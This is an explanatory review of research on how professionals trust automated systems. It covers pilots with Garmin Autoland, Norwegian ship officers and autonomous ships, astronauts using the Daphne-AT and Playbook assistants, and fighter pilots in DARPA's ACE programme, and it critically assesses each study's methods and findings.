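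In *He Says, She Says*, Joe and Deanna Casey, a married couple who are both flight instructors, disagree about the crew's decision to leave Autoland on. Joe Casey argues that this was not a real save, since two conscious pilots could have handled the problem themselves. In his experience of thousands of practice decompressions, the pilots who cope best take the controls first, while the worst start by pressing buttons, often the wrong ones. He worries that praise for Autoland will teach pilots to start with a button. Deanna Casey thinks the crew made a right decision, though not the only right one. She would probably have flown the aircraft herself, and she expects future training to tell pilots in that position to switch Autoland off. With it off, the crew could have chosen their own runway and told controllers that they were well, which might have spared the emergency services a trip.

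Joe Casey's argument about skill is stronger as a warning about training than as a criticism of this crew. He has watched pilots make mistakes pressing buttons under stress, but this crew didn't have to press any. Switching Autoland off would have given them more to do in cloud and ice while they were still trying to understand the failure.

The disagreement arises partly because Autoland acts earlier than Auto GCAS. An alert F-16 pilot will almost always pull up before Auto GCAS acts, so an activation is good evidence that the pilot needs help. Autoland responded to the cabin pressure and took over from two pilots who already had their masks on. It could hardly have waited until they were about to crash, because it needs time to reach an airport. A system that acts this early will sometimes take over from people who can cope, so it matters more that they can easily take back control and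 correct the information it has sent to others.

By October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, but Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counted only one real activation. Joe Casey put the total flying time with Autoland at about 250,000 hours when that activation happened. By the time all the pilots AFRL studied trusted Auto GCAS, it had made 1,670 test recoveries and several well-known saves. Autoland's owners have only one emergency on which to base their trust, and the system activated in that emergency without anyone pressing the button.

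## Ship officers and autonomous ships

Most ship officers have had to form an opinion of autonomous ships, which navigate and steer themselves with few or no people aboard, without ever having worked on one. They have even less experience to judge from than Autoland's owners. Asbjørn Lein Aalberg, a researcher at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), has led what are probably the largest studies of those opinions. He found that officers on Norwegian ships mostly trust the automation they already have, but that seafarers generally doubt that autonomous ships will make the sea safer.

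### Professional pride and trust

In 2023, roughly 6,900 seafarers on Norwegian ships answered a survey about automation. In *Pride and mistrust?*, Aalberg (2024) analysed the answers of 2,016 bridge officers, the captains and mates who navigate. Norwegian SciTech News' *Proud seafarers have strong doubts about the safety of autonomous ships* reports that 1,789 of them were Norwegian and 2.4 percent were women.

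Respondents rated statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). Aalberg's slides for *Increased autonomy of maritime transport* give these averages:

| Measure | Example of a statement | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the automation on board | "I can rely on the automated shipboard systems" | 4.08 |
| Trust in increased autonomy | Autonomous vessels will make seafaring safer | 2.19 |
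| Professional commitment | "I am proud to be a seafarer" | 4.67 |

The gap between the first two scores is less striking given that the first is for bridge officers, the second is for all the seafarers, and the statements differ. An officer who expected autonomous ships to be exactly as safe as today's would have no reason to agree that they will make seafaring safer.

Aalberg then used a regression to estimate how officers' trust in autonomy varied with their professional commitment, controlling for factors including age, experience, type of ship and trust in existing automation. Each extra point of commitment was associated with 21 percent less trust in autonomy. The association was strongest among younger officers.

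At the average trust score, 21 percent is about 0.46 of a point. Few officers can have differed by a whole point of commitment, since the average was 4.67 and about half the respondents gave the top mark for pride. Even an officer one point less committed than average would have scored about 2.65 for trust in autonomy, still below the neutral mark of 3. So pride may help explain why some officers are more sceptical than others, but it can't explain most of the scepticism they share. *Pride and mistrust?* acknowledges that the regression explained little of the variation in trust.

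### What officers worry about

About half of the bridge officers (1,009) also answered an open question. Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik analysed these answers with a structural topic model, a statistical method that finds words that tend to occur together and treats each answer as a mixture of topics. Researchers name the topics and choose how many there are, so the total of twelve is partly their decision.

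Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* presents the topics as twelve reasons for low confidence. Aalberg's doctoral thesis, *Safety Implications of Maritime Bridge Officers' Trust in Automated and Autonomous Technology* (2026), describes them more cautiously, as factors that officers think matter for safety. The difference is important, because an officer who asks for backup systems may be quite willing to accept a ship that has them. The twelve topics fall into five groups:

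| Concern | Topics | Example from the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical doubts | Reliability; backup systems; coping with different conditions | An autonomous ship might not take the bad-weather route in waves of more than 4 metres |
| Work besides navigation | Important tasks; emergencies; enough crew | Who will evacuate the passengers? |
| Human control | Reliability together with human control; manual override; people on board | Today's systems have too many unreliable sensors to go unsupervised |
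| Skill and attention | Competence and awareness | Crews grow lazy because they expect an alarm for everything |
| Introduction of the systems | Ease of use and training; gradual introduction | Competent outsiders should assess the companies' proposals |

The technical doubts are claims about the system that tests could settle. Some are based on experience, such as the complaint about sensors, which officers use every day. Others are guesses about a design the officer hasn't seen. Designers ought to be able to say how a ship would handle a total power failure, for example, but an officer's question about it isn't evidence that the ship would handle one badly.

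Officers also know things about traffic that designers could easily miss. Ferry captains told Aalberg that in some waters they customarily give way to large cruise ships, even when the written rules give the ferry priority. The cruise ships' crews have come to expect this. A program that followed the rules exactly would hold its course, which the captains thought could endanger the ferry.

Aalberg was surprised by how many officers worried most that their own skills and attention would decline from sitting idle and relying too heavily on the technology. They also fear that crews will stop looking out of the window for problems and wait for an alarm instead. This differs from the complaint on the John S. McCain, which was about false alarms.

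Human control is partly a question of authority. Captains who answer for a ship but can't direct it lose something they value, whether or not the ship is less safe. There is also a safety argument for human control. Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, point out that automation tends to fail suddenly and in the hardest conditions. The person who has to take over may be out of practice and have little idea of what has been happening.

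Many of the officers want people to supervise the automation and step in when it fails, but Frizell and Weir think people are bad at this job, as Hawley did after studying the Patriot crews. They would either keep a person in control, with automation helping, or automate a whole task so thoroughly that nobody needs to step in. An override would give officers the authority they want, but it would do less for safety if the officer holding it had spent the past six hours watching a screen.

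None of the twelve topics is fear of losing one's job. This is weak evidence that officers don't fear it, because the survey didn't ask about job security, but Aalberg also saw no sign of this fear among the ferry crews he studied. The closest topic is staffing, where one officer wrote that automation shouldn't become an excuse to cut the safety crew. Like airline pilots' objections to smaller crews, this argument can serve the profession's interests and still be right.

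### Do experienced officers know best?

The surveys may mean that officers distrust autonomous ships because they know the sea. If so, more experienced officers would probably be more sceptical, and also better at noticing when automation goes wrong.

Chan (2024), in *Transition towards autonomous shipping*, surveyed 100 seafarers and found that they generally liked automation as a tool but didn't want it to replace them. Their views barely differed by age, rank or time at sea. The main exception was that people with more than 15 years at sea thought alarms less helpful than newcomers did, perhaps because they had heard more false ones. With only 100 people split into several groups, the survey could have missed moderate differences.

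Chan then put 60 people, one at a time, on the simulated bridge of a large container ship. Half were qualified officers and half were trainees with at least a year at sea. Each had paperwork to do while the autopilot steered. After 12.5 minutes the gyrocompass, which gives the autopilot its heading, began to drift, and the ship turned left by one degree a minute. The main display kept showing the original course. The participants could have caught the error from the second gyrocompass, the magnetic compass or the movement of the clouds. After another 12.5 minutes, an alarm sounded because the ship was too far off its track.

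Only 18 of the 60 participants recognised the fault, and half of those did so only after the alarm. Which five-minute video they had watched beforehand mattered more than their rank. Of the 30 who had watched one about complacency and automation bias, 15 recognised the fault, compared with 3 of the 30 who had watched one about the equipment.

This is evidence against the idea that experience at sea makes officers good judges of automation. It also supports one of their worries, because it shows how easily a crew can stop checking. Officers probably know best what a crew does in bad weather or an evacuation, and so what an autonomous ship would have to be able to do. But they can't tell from that knowledge how often such a ship would fail.

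### Does pride bias them?

The other reading is that officers reject autonomous ships as a threat to their identity. Seafarers have long taken pride in using their own judgement. Norwegian SciTech News' *New technology may weaken seafarers' professional judgment* (2020) describes opposition to rules written on land as almost part of seafarers' identity, and an autonomous ship would carry such rules in its software. Aalberg's thesis suggests that mistrust may come from an unspoken worry that seamanship and professional independence will be pushed aside.

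The link between commitment and distrust fits this, but it also has other explanations. Committed officers may have thought harder about the risks, and controlling for years of experience wouldn't remove that difference. Aalberg suggests that proud young officers are especially sceptical because they have more to lose. The survey didn't test this explanation, but it is plausible because, as *Implications of autonomous shipping for maritime education and training* points out, many experienced seafarers will have retired before a significant share of ships is autonomous.

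Officers don't distrust the automation they already have, as they ought to if pride simply made them hostile to machines. Fieldwork on three Norwegian ferry routes suggests why. For *Does it do the same as we would?* (2024), Aalberg, Holen and colleagues spent nine days aboard and interviewed 31 seafarers. The ferries can follow a set route, adjust their own speed and, in some cases, dock themselves. The system can't avoid other vessels, so the officers still have to keep watch.

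The ferry crews were sceptical of the automated system at first but came to trust it after using it and seeing that it sailed much as they would. Their professional identity gave them a standard for judging it. Some of their dislikes were unrelated to safety, such as losing the pleasure of steering by hand, or passengers wondering what the captain was doing. They valued having both officers free to keep a lookout, and knowing that the ferry would stop if the navigator fell ill.

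Ferry crews sometimes relied too much on the automation. As a ferry nears the dock, an alarm tells the crew to take over, and if nobody does, the ferry makes an emergency stop and holds its position. Procedures required crews to take control at any alarm, but in fog some deliberately ignored it so that the ferry would stop and give them time to look around before docking. Aalberg leaves open whether this was skilful adaptation or a drift into unsafe habits. Ignoring the alarm probably made docking calmer, but it turned the last safeguard into a routine step, with no backup if the stop failed.

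So pride didn't stop these officers from trusting automation, and may have helped them judge it. But they could switch the system on and off as they liked, and Norwegian SciTech News reports that all of them remained sceptical about the coming changes. Their trust was specific in Lee and See's sense, covering the system they had used but not ships that might take over their job.

### Opinions formed before use

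Hardly any of the officers surveyed can have had comparable experience. When *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* (2022) appeared, only one ferry in the world regularly used both automatic crossing and automatic docking, and it still had a crew. Aalberg warns that some opinions may rest on rumours or vague impressions. F-16 pilots also passed on rumours about Auto GCAS in its first year, but their trust rose greatly as it began to save people.

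The surveys are good evidence of what officers expect and what they would want before they cooperated, but not of how safe autonomous ships are or what the same officers would do on the bridge of one. In section 1, aviators' trust scores didn't predict their use of automation that was running in front of them. A score for a ship the respondent has never seen is likely to predict even less. The written answers may also be unrepresentative, because the half of the officers who gave them may have been more worried than the rest.

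A better design would question the same people before and after they used the technology. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset on passenger acceptance during autonomous ferry public trials*, did this with a sample of 884 passengers on a small autonomous ferry in Trondheim in 2022. Passengers aren't responsible for the ferry, so their answers can't substitute for a captain's. But researchers could do the same with officers on the Lavik–Oppedal crossing in western Norway, where the roads authority has required new ferries, due from autumn 2026, to run with minimal human intervention.

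### What a naval commander can judge

A warship's commanding officer has to rely on the officer of the watch while sleeping. The commander knows that officer's qualifications and has seen them handle traffic. After a mistake, the commander can ask the officer to explain their reasoning, and probably remembers making similar mistakes at the same age.

In a paper from the engineering consultancy BMT, Frizell and Weir argue that a commander cannot judge a machine by its history of appraisal and promotion, or by remembering what it was like to be in its position. People also trust a colleague to improvise when something unexpected happens, because they know roughly how other people think. They can only set a machine tasks and measure its performance, which tells them little about how it will act in situations outside the tests.

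This argument is right about the unexpected, but it overstates how carefully navies judge people. The McCain's captain signed a sailor's qualification card on the day the man came aboard. Machines also have an advantage that Frizell and Weir don't discuss. If fifty ships run identical software, a commander can judge it by its record on all fifty, whereas a new watch officer has only their own record. The software's combined record would be most useful for routine passages and least useful in battle, when damage to the ship could create conditions that no test had covered.

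In *Human-machine teaming for Artificial Chief Engineer* (2022), Mansor, an engineer at Rolls-Royce, describes software that decides which engines and generators a ship should run, a role that a commander would normally give to a person. The software is intended for vessels with small crews or none. Mansor had Royal Navy advisers try it on a simulated destroyer in three modes. It could act and tell them what it had done, act unless they vetoed the decision within a set time, or wait for their approval.

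When the software acted without asking for approval, the advisers found most of its decisions logical and its display clear. When they had to approve or veto a decision, they said the display gave them too little information and was hard to interpret quickly, though only the buttons had been added. Mansor suggests that people may examine a machine's decisions more closely when they have the final authority. If so, the advisers' satisfaction when the software acted alone is poor evidence that they understood it, because they did not have to understand it in that mode.

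There were too few advisers for statistical tests, and each episode lasted about 15 minutes. The advisers said that trust in a machine might take time to develop, as it does between people. Engineers on a crewed ship could spend that time working alongside the software, but the people responsible for an uncrewed ship would have to judge the software from a distance, mainly by what it reported about itself.

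## Space crews and automated help in emergencies

The Space Shuttle could land automatically, but no crew ever let it fly itself all the way to the runway. On the third flight, in March 1982, the astronauts left the automatic system on for part of the final approach and took over shortly before touchdown. The Shuttle came down as a glider, so it had only one chance to land. The usual objection to automatic landing was that if the system failed close to the ground, a pilot who had only been watching would have a few seconds to get the feel of the vehicle and correct its path.

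That argument is good for a task that pilots do well by hand, such as landing the Shuttle, which commanders practised hundreds of times in a modified business jet. It applies much less to a life-support fault on the way to Mars. The crew may never have seen such a fault before, and on present missions they wouldn't have to diagnose it alone.

### Forty-two minutes for an answer

When something breaks near Earth, specialists in mission control study the spacecraft's data, work out what has failed and talk the crew through the repair. From Mars, a question and its answer can take up to 42 minutes to travel both ways, according to Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson in *Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight*. Texas A&M Engineering expects crews on the way to Mars to lose all contact for days to weeks at a time.

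The delay hinders diagnosis most, because diagnosis usually takes several exchanges. If the carbon dioxide reading starts to rise, for example, the data might fit either a clogged filter or a faulty sensor. The crew reports the problem, and mission control's request to check the filter arrives 42 minutes later. The crew replies that the filter is clean and waits another 42 minutes for the next instruction. These two exchanges take 84 minutes even if mission control answers immediately. Mission control also receives the spacecraft's data up to 21 minutes late, so a fast leak could kill the crew before anyone on the ground saw the first sign of it.

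*Effect of Explanations in AI-Assisted Anomaly Treatment for Human Spaceflight Missions* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2022) proposes an onboard AI agent as the crew's first point of contact in an emergency. The crew might rely on the agent without trusting it much, because there is nobody else to ask in time.

### How Daphne-AT diagnoses a fault

The best-studied assistant of this kind is Daphne-AT, which researchers at Texas A&M University developed with NASA funding. It deals with faults in the life-support system. Selva, Josan and colleagues (2022), in *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*, and Texas A&M Engineering describe how it works:

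1. It reads live data from the life-support system, such as oxygen and carbon dioxide levels, and alerts the crew when a value leaves its normal range.
2. It searches for faults that could explain the readings. For this it mainly uses a knowledge graph, a database of several hundred linked entries on components, the faults they can develop and the procedures that fix them.
3. It shows the crew the likely cause and the procedure for dealing with it.
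4. The crew decides what to do and makes the repair.

The crew could reject a diagnosis but couldn't correct it. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* that the first version of Daphne-AT had no way to take in what the crew observed. In the example above, an astronaut could see that the filter was clean, but Daphne-AT would still have treated a clogged filter as a possibility. The researchers then began work on a version that asks the crew to inspect the filter and revises its diagnosis based on what they find.

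### Students in a simulated habitat

In the first laboratory test, 12 people with a scientific or technical background, about 25 years old on average, worked in a 3D computer model of a space habitat. They each had to resolve five faults with Daphne-AT and five without it. Josan, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, report these averages:

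| Measure | With Daphne-AT | Without | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults resolved, out of 5 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 0.002 |
| Mental workload | 45.5 | 66.0 | 0.002 |
| Situational awareness | 5.19 | 4.41 | 0.052 |

Participants resolved 82 percent of the spacecraft faults with the virtual assistant Daphne-AT and 54 percent without it. They were also faster with it, according to the later journal article, *Virtual Assistant for Spacecraft Anomaly Resolution* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2025). More than 70 percent of them considered Daphne-AT reliable and trustworthy.

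Situational awareness means knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next. The early report called the improvement in situational awareness marginal, and the journal article reports no significant change in the total score. Two components of the score did improve. Participants felt that the situation demanded less of their attention and that they understood it better.

Workload fell without any sign of a drop in awareness, which is encouraging because people who hand work to a machine often lose track of what it is doing. However, the participants rated their own awareness, and people can't report what they have failed to notice. The officers of the Royal Majesty, for example, would probably have reported low workload and good awareness until about ten o'clock on the night the ship ran aground. The study also measured how much the assistant helped, but not how people respond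 when it gives them a wrong diagnosis.

### Experienced crews in HERA

The researchers then moved Daphne-AT to the Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA), a habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston where crews of four live as if on a space mission. *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) reports 16 participants on four 45-day missions. (Texas A&M Engineering says there were eight crews, but *Validation of Self-Scheduling Countermeasures in NASA's HERA Campaign 6*, about another experiment in the same campaign, also reports 16 people and four missions.) The participants included NASA engineers, pilots and other professionals.

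On the first mission, which ended in December 2021, each crew member worked alone on six faults, three with the assistant Daphne-AT and three without. The four crew members then worked as a group on six harder faults, again with Daphne-AT for half.

In HERA, Daphne-AT made no significant difference to how long crew members took to resolve faults. Daniel Selva, who led the research, told Texas A&M Engineering that training and experience probably explain part of the contrast with the laboratory results. The researchers had only a limited number of faults to present, and the HERA crews had spent more time with the assistant and had more chances to resolve different faults.

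If Selva is right, the crews may have learned to recognise many of the faults themselves, so an assistant couldn't save them much time. HERA would then be a poor test of the case that matters most on the way to Mars, a fault that nobody aboard has practised. The laboratory test would have the opposite weakness, since real astronauts would know their life-support system far better than the students did.

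The habitat itself may also have hidden a benefit. In the laboratory, participants made repairs in a computer model, while in HERA they handled real hardware. If the assistant cuts diagnosis from 6 minutes to 3 and the repair takes 4 minutes, the total falls from 10 minutes to 7, or by 30 percent. If the repair takes 24 minutes, the same 3 minutes are only a tenth of the total, which is much harder to detect when people work at different speeds. (These times are invented.)

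Daphne-AT was also harder to use in HERA. Astronauts with their hands full needed to talk to it, but its speech recognition worked much worse there, probably because of echoes in the habitat. Dutta and colleagues had to add a list of words that sound alike, such as "two" and "too", and eventually abandoned the conversational interface for the HERA missions. The show notes for Selva's interview with the podcast network TWiT (2025) list emergency charts, training and interface design among the assistant's real-world limitations. If a crew already has a good chart for a fault, Daphne-AT has to be better than the chart to be worth consulting.

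Finally, sixteen people may be too few to reveal a modest saving, and the group sessions had only four crews to compare. Daphne-AT may still help experts, but the HERA result means that the improvement among students is not a reliable guide to how much an astronaut would gain.

### How much the HERA crews trusted it

Participants in both studies filled in Jian's trust checklist, the questionnaire described in section 1.

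| Participants | Average trust score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, working alone | 30.67 | 2.83 |
| HERA, working alone | 25.95 | 3.03 |
| HERA, in groups of four | 30.60 | 3.14 |

*Evaluation of Trust in a Virtual Assistant Utilized for Enhancing Crew Autonomy* (Josan, 2024) describes the laboratory participants as novices and the HERA crews as experts. Among those working alone, experts' average trust in the assistant was 4.7 points lower than novices', but the standard error of the difference is about 4.1, so a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

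Trust rose from solo to group work, perhaps because crew members reassured each other or because the harder faults made the assistant more useful. On the first mission, greater experience with Daphne-AT may also have contributed, since the group sessions came later.

Josan doesn't say how she combined the checklist's twelve ratings, so it is hard to tell whether 30 is a high score. If she reversed the distrust ratings and added everything up, the neutral score would be 48, and a score of 30 would mean that even the students distrusted Daphne-AT. If she subtracted the distrust ratings from the trust ratings, the neutral score would be 8 and the maximum 44, so 30 would be high. The second method fits much better with the 70 percent of laboratory participants who thought the assistant trustworthy.

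### Do explanations help?

An astronaut who can't consult mission control has to judge a diagnosis partly by the reasons given for it. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) assigned each of 30 people to an AI agent of high, medium or low accuracy. Everyone diagnosed faults in two sessions, one in which the agent explained its recommendations and one in which it didn't.

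People performed better when they got explanations. They also trusted the agent more, felt more confident in their answers and reported better situational awareness. The agent's accuracy affected their performance, workload and confidence, but had no significant effect on their trust.

This combination is worrying because calibrated trust should depend on accuracy. Accuracy affected participants' confidence, so those with the least accurate agent did notice that something was harder, but they may have blamed the task or themselves. However, the experiment was less able to detect effects of accuracy than effects of explanations. Each person used the agent both with and without explanations, but at only one level of accuracy. Accuracy levels were therefore compared across different groups of about ten people, and a moderate effect on trust could have gone undetected.

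The researchers' 2022 paper suggested that explanations might make crews more likely to follow the agent's recommendations. But if explanations raise trust in a poor agent as much as in a good one, they will increase misuse as well as reduce disuse. Performance was better with explanations, which suggests that they did more good than harm on average in this experiment.

A later experiment, reported in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), tested what happens when the agent's diagnosis is uncertain. Participants received basic explanations in one session and advanced ones in the other. In the carbon dioxide example, a basic explanation might describe a clogged filter as "likely", while an advanced one would give a numerical likelihood and detailed reasons for it. Only half the faults had a fairly clear cause.

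All the measures, including performance, trust and reliance, fell when the diagnosis was uncertain. The advanced explanations improved performance most in those cases. People's trust therefore responded to the agent's uncertainty, although in the earlier experiment it had not clearly responded to the agent's accuracy. One plausible reason is that people can see a stated likelihood at once, but can learn how accurate an agent is only by finding out whether it was right in many cases. Astronauts on a long mission may see too few real faults to learn this.

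### Trust in a scheduling tool

A fault also disrupts the rest of the day's work. At present, a large team of flight controllers draws up the astronauts' timetable, and when the astronauts fall behind, they agree on changes with the ground. A crew far from Earth would have to rearrange its own day, so NASA has been testing a program called Playbook. The user drags activities onto a timeline, and the program marks in red any that break a constraint.

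Marquez, Sullivan and Karasinski, in *The Role of Trust and Usability in Enabling Spaceflight Crew Autonomy*, trained 31 people to use Playbook, a scheduling tool. One group had to fit 24 activities into a nearly empty schedule, and the other had to rearrange an existing schedule to make room for higher-priority activities. After nine trials, participants rated their trust in Playbook at 5.94 out of 7 on average, and the two groups' averages differed by only 0.02.

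Trust was not significantly related to how trusting people were of automation in general, how confident they were with technology, how heavy they found the workload or how much planning experience they had. Most had little planning experience, so the study could hardly have detected an effect of it. Trust was related to how people rated the software:

| Quality of the software | Correlation with trust |
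|---|---|
| Attractiveness | 0.69 |
| Dependability | 0.67 |
| Efficiency | 0.64 |
| Stimulation | 0.59 |
| Novelty | 0.51 |
| Clarity | 0.41 |

Marquez and colleagues conclude that making such tools easier to use may be a new way to increase trust, but their data are also consistent with less interesting explanations. The link with dependability is partly built in, because the trust questionnaire also asks whether the system is dependable. People who liked Playbook may also have rated it highly on every question, especially since they filled in both questionnaires after the last trial.

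Playbook worked consistently throughout, so the participants' high trust was justified, but the study can't show whether that trust would have fallen if the program had started to miss broken constraints. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with trust and clarity most weakly, although with so few participants this order may be due to chance. People who trust software because they find it attractive may go on trusting it after it becomes unreliable. Clarity should matter more for calibrated trust, because it helps the crew see what the program is doing.

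### What astronauts say they want

In the summer of 2025, Stephanie Anderson, a doctoral student at Colorado State University, sent a survey to 123 people in NASA's astronaut office and its office for analog astronauts, who take part in simulated missions on the ground. Anderson (2026) reports in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* that 27 started the survey and 25 finished. None of the respondents favoured AI making decisions fully autonomously. Most wanted AI to collaborate with people or serve as a tool for them, and nearly all wanted a human override always available.

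The survey described four situations, from routine checks to a micrometeorite that punctures the hull. The most popular role for AI was usually an assistant that carries out commands under supervision. Respondents demanded more reliability as the situations became more serious, and in one situation 92 percent wanted the AI to be free of errors at least 99 percent of the time. Respondents would accept greater risks from AI in scientific experiments than in life support.

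None of the 25 respondents favoured full autonomy, but this does not mean that no astronaut does. Anderson calculates a margin of error of 17.6 percentage points, but that figure is for an evenly divided opinion and does not show how many supporters the survey could have missed. If 12 of the 123 people favoured full autonomy, a random sample of 25 would include none of them about one time in 18. Support of nearly 10 percent would therefore be hard to rule out even with a random sample.

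The sample was not random, because people chose whether to answer, and 98 of the 123 did not finish the survey. Only eight of those who started it had flown in space. The survey is decent evidence that a preference for human control is common among these people, but it can't show how common, or what any of them would do if the cabin were losing air and messages took 20 minutes to reach mission control.

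The written comments are more informative than the percentages because they show what the preferences depend on. One respondent complained that current AI "will confidently tell you lies" and said a human crewmate who behaved like that would never be allowed to fly. Another would be more comfortable with a system that had outperformed humans, even if it couldn't explain every decision. A third thought the acceptable risk depended on whether a mistake could do permanent damage before a person had time to step in.

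The override that almost everyone wanted would help mainly with slower mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis of a gradual rise in carbon dioxide.

Some respondents proposed ways to make trust easier to earn. One wanted the AI "frozen" before flight, so that the version aboard would stay identical to the one on the ground and people could test it in the same situations. This would make the system's test record a better guide to its behaviour, but a frozen system couldn't learn from a fault it had misdiagnosed. Another suggested that the AI give only brief reasons during an emergency and keep a detailed log for later. All the respondents wanted to help develop and train any AI they would fly with. The Auto GCAS test pilots had likewise helped to develop the system they came to trust.

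### Assistants in orbit and beyond

Astronauts have had a little experience with AI assistants in space. CIMON, a talking assistant based on IBM's software, went to the International Space Station in 2018. It depended on computers on Earth, so it could not have helped a crew that had lost contact with the ground.

Bensch and colleagues interviewed 3 astronauts, who had spent about 900 days in space between them, and 12 engineers, scientists and instructors. Several had direct experience with CIMON. One engineer said that everything they had tried so far had "worked very poorly", and another wanted an assistant to work "ten times out of ten". An instructor would not yet use an assistant for safety-critical tasks such as spacewalks, but would accept one in a supporting role.

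No assistant will meet the ten-out-of-ten standard, and mission control doesn't either, so whether to use one depends on the alternative. Another instructor was sure that space station crews would always rather talk to the person on the ground they had trained with, and saw no advantage in asking an AI instead. A third instructor pointed out that crews on Mars could not have that conversation in real time. An astronaut could therefore sensibly refuse an assistant's help in Earth orbit but accept help from the same software on Mars, without trusting it more.

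More recent designs try to remove the dependence on Earth. *AI4U, Digital Assistant for Operations* (Baron, Marche and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant from the French space agency CNES that runs entirely on local computers. It handles simple commands, such as switching on a light, with a fast program that matches them to a fixed list. It passes harder questions to a language model, which can look up answers in onboard manuals. A crew has tried it at the Mars Desert Research Station, a simulated Mars base on Earth. According to Space.com's *NASA and Google test AI medical assistant for astronaut missions*, NASA and Google are testing a medical assistant for crews who can't reach a doctor, but it too is still a proof of concept.

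Crews on flights to the Moon are under less pressure to rely on automated help. Amazon's Alexa voice assistant flew on Artemis I as a technology demonstration, but that flight had no crew. The Artemis II astronauts, who returned safely from their trip around the Moon in 2026, could reach mission control by radio within seconds, except while they were behind the Moon. For most of the flight, they could have asked Houston about a fault and had an answer almost as quickly as a crew on the space station.

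## Fighter and test pilots with autonomous aircraft

Fighter pilots are testing software that takes over large parts of their job, while astronauts have so far asked AI assistants for advice and help with small tasks. In some tests, the software flies the pilot's aircraft through a dogfight while the pilot manages the wider mission. In others, the pilot flies as usual and also directs uncrewed aircraft, which the US Air Force calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs).

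When software controls a pilot's own aircraft, a mistake by the software can kill the pilot, but the pilot can see and feel what it is doing. Pilots directing collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) are less exposed to those aircraft's mistakes, but usually have to judge them from a distance, through a display.

### Inferring trust during a dogfight

The Pentagon's research agency DARPA set up its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme to develop dogfighting software that pilots would trust as much as its abilities justified. Programs from eight teams competed in the AlphaDogfight contest, and the winner then beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course 5–0 in simulated dogfights. Javorsek (2022), in *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, attributes the win to better aiming and decisions.

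ACE's researchers looked for signs of trust in pilots' behavior during a dogfight. Javorsek, an Air Force colonel, describes giving the pilot a mission commander's work while the software flies, and using a helmet-mounted eye tracker to see how the pilot divides their attention. He also suggests counting flight hours per disengagement, as developers of self-driving cars count miles per disengagement.

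In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) tested real-time measures of pilots' trust during real flights. Nine pilots each managed a mission while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded when pilots disengaged the agent, how much they checked on it and how hard they worked, and validated these measures against conventional trust ratings.

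These measures don't show whether the trust was deserved. The officers of the Royal Majesty left their navigation system on for 33 hours and hardly checked it, so they would have scored as very trusting. Highland and colleagues left it to later work to classify trust as too high, too low or appropriate.

*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) uses a rule from earlier research to classify when a pilot trusts software too much or too little. The rule compares three probabilities: the software's chance of success (*A*), the pilot's chance of success flying by hand (*M*), and the pilot's estimate of the software's chance (*T*). The pilot overtrusts the software if *T* > *M* > *A*, and undertrusts it if *T* < *M* < *A*. Taylor worked at SoarTech, the company that led the first phase of ACE's trust research, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*.

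Suppose the software would win from a certain position 80 percent of the time and the pilot 60 percent. A pilot who puts the software's chance at 50 percent undertrusts it, and taking over would lower the chance of winning by 20 percentage points. A pilot who puts it at 65 percent is also wrong, but the error does not count under the rule because that estimate still favors leaving the software on, which is the better choice.

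The rule doesn't account for pilots who misjudge themselves. If this pilot correctly puts the software's chance of success at 80 percent but overestimates their own at 85, they will take over, and their trust in the software will still count as correct under the rule. The students in section 1 who preferred their own answers to those of a more accurate aid may have made this kind of mistake.

The software's chance of success is also hard to calculate during a fight. SoarTech tried showing pilots an estimate for the next 30 seconds, along with an indicator of whether the software was on the offensive or defensive. Pilots found the indicator useful, though some wanted to see it only when the software was on the defensive. Taylor concluded that the estimate had to be reliable to be useful, and that a display meant to calibrate trust must sometimes lead the pilot to trust the software less.

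### Directing the pilot's attention

A pilot who is busy managing a mission may check the autopilot too rarely, or so often that the other work suffers. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) describes a test of a system meant to help pilots divide their attention, in research partly funded by ACE. The researchers ran the experiment in live flight but simulated the autonomous agents' control of the aircraft. During combat manoeuvres, participants worked on related tasks that didn't involve flying, with and without the attention system. The researchers measured gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust.

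With the attention system, the pilots performed better overall, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower workload. The extra trust could be justified, because a pilot prompted to look at the right moment is safer with the same autopilot. But the extra trust is only an improvement if the pilots had trusted the autopilot too little before.

The headline results also leave out whether the pilots monitored the autopilot better. The pilots could have performed better on the other tasks and had a lower workload because the system directed their attention well, or because they watched the autopilot less. Inserting occasional autopilot errors and counting how many the pilots caught would help distinguish these explanations.

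### An aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot

Trust can also vary within a single flight. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studied a two-seat light aircraft that the Toronto company Ribbit had fitted with software that can taxi, take off, cruise and land. A safety pilot on board could disengage the software at any time. Ribbit's tests from 2021 to 2023 produced about 200 hours of data.

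Two test pilots and three engineers later watched recordings of their own flights and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much they had trusted the software and how much trust they had needed to leave it in control. In this model, the pilot takes over when the trust needed exceeds the trust they have.

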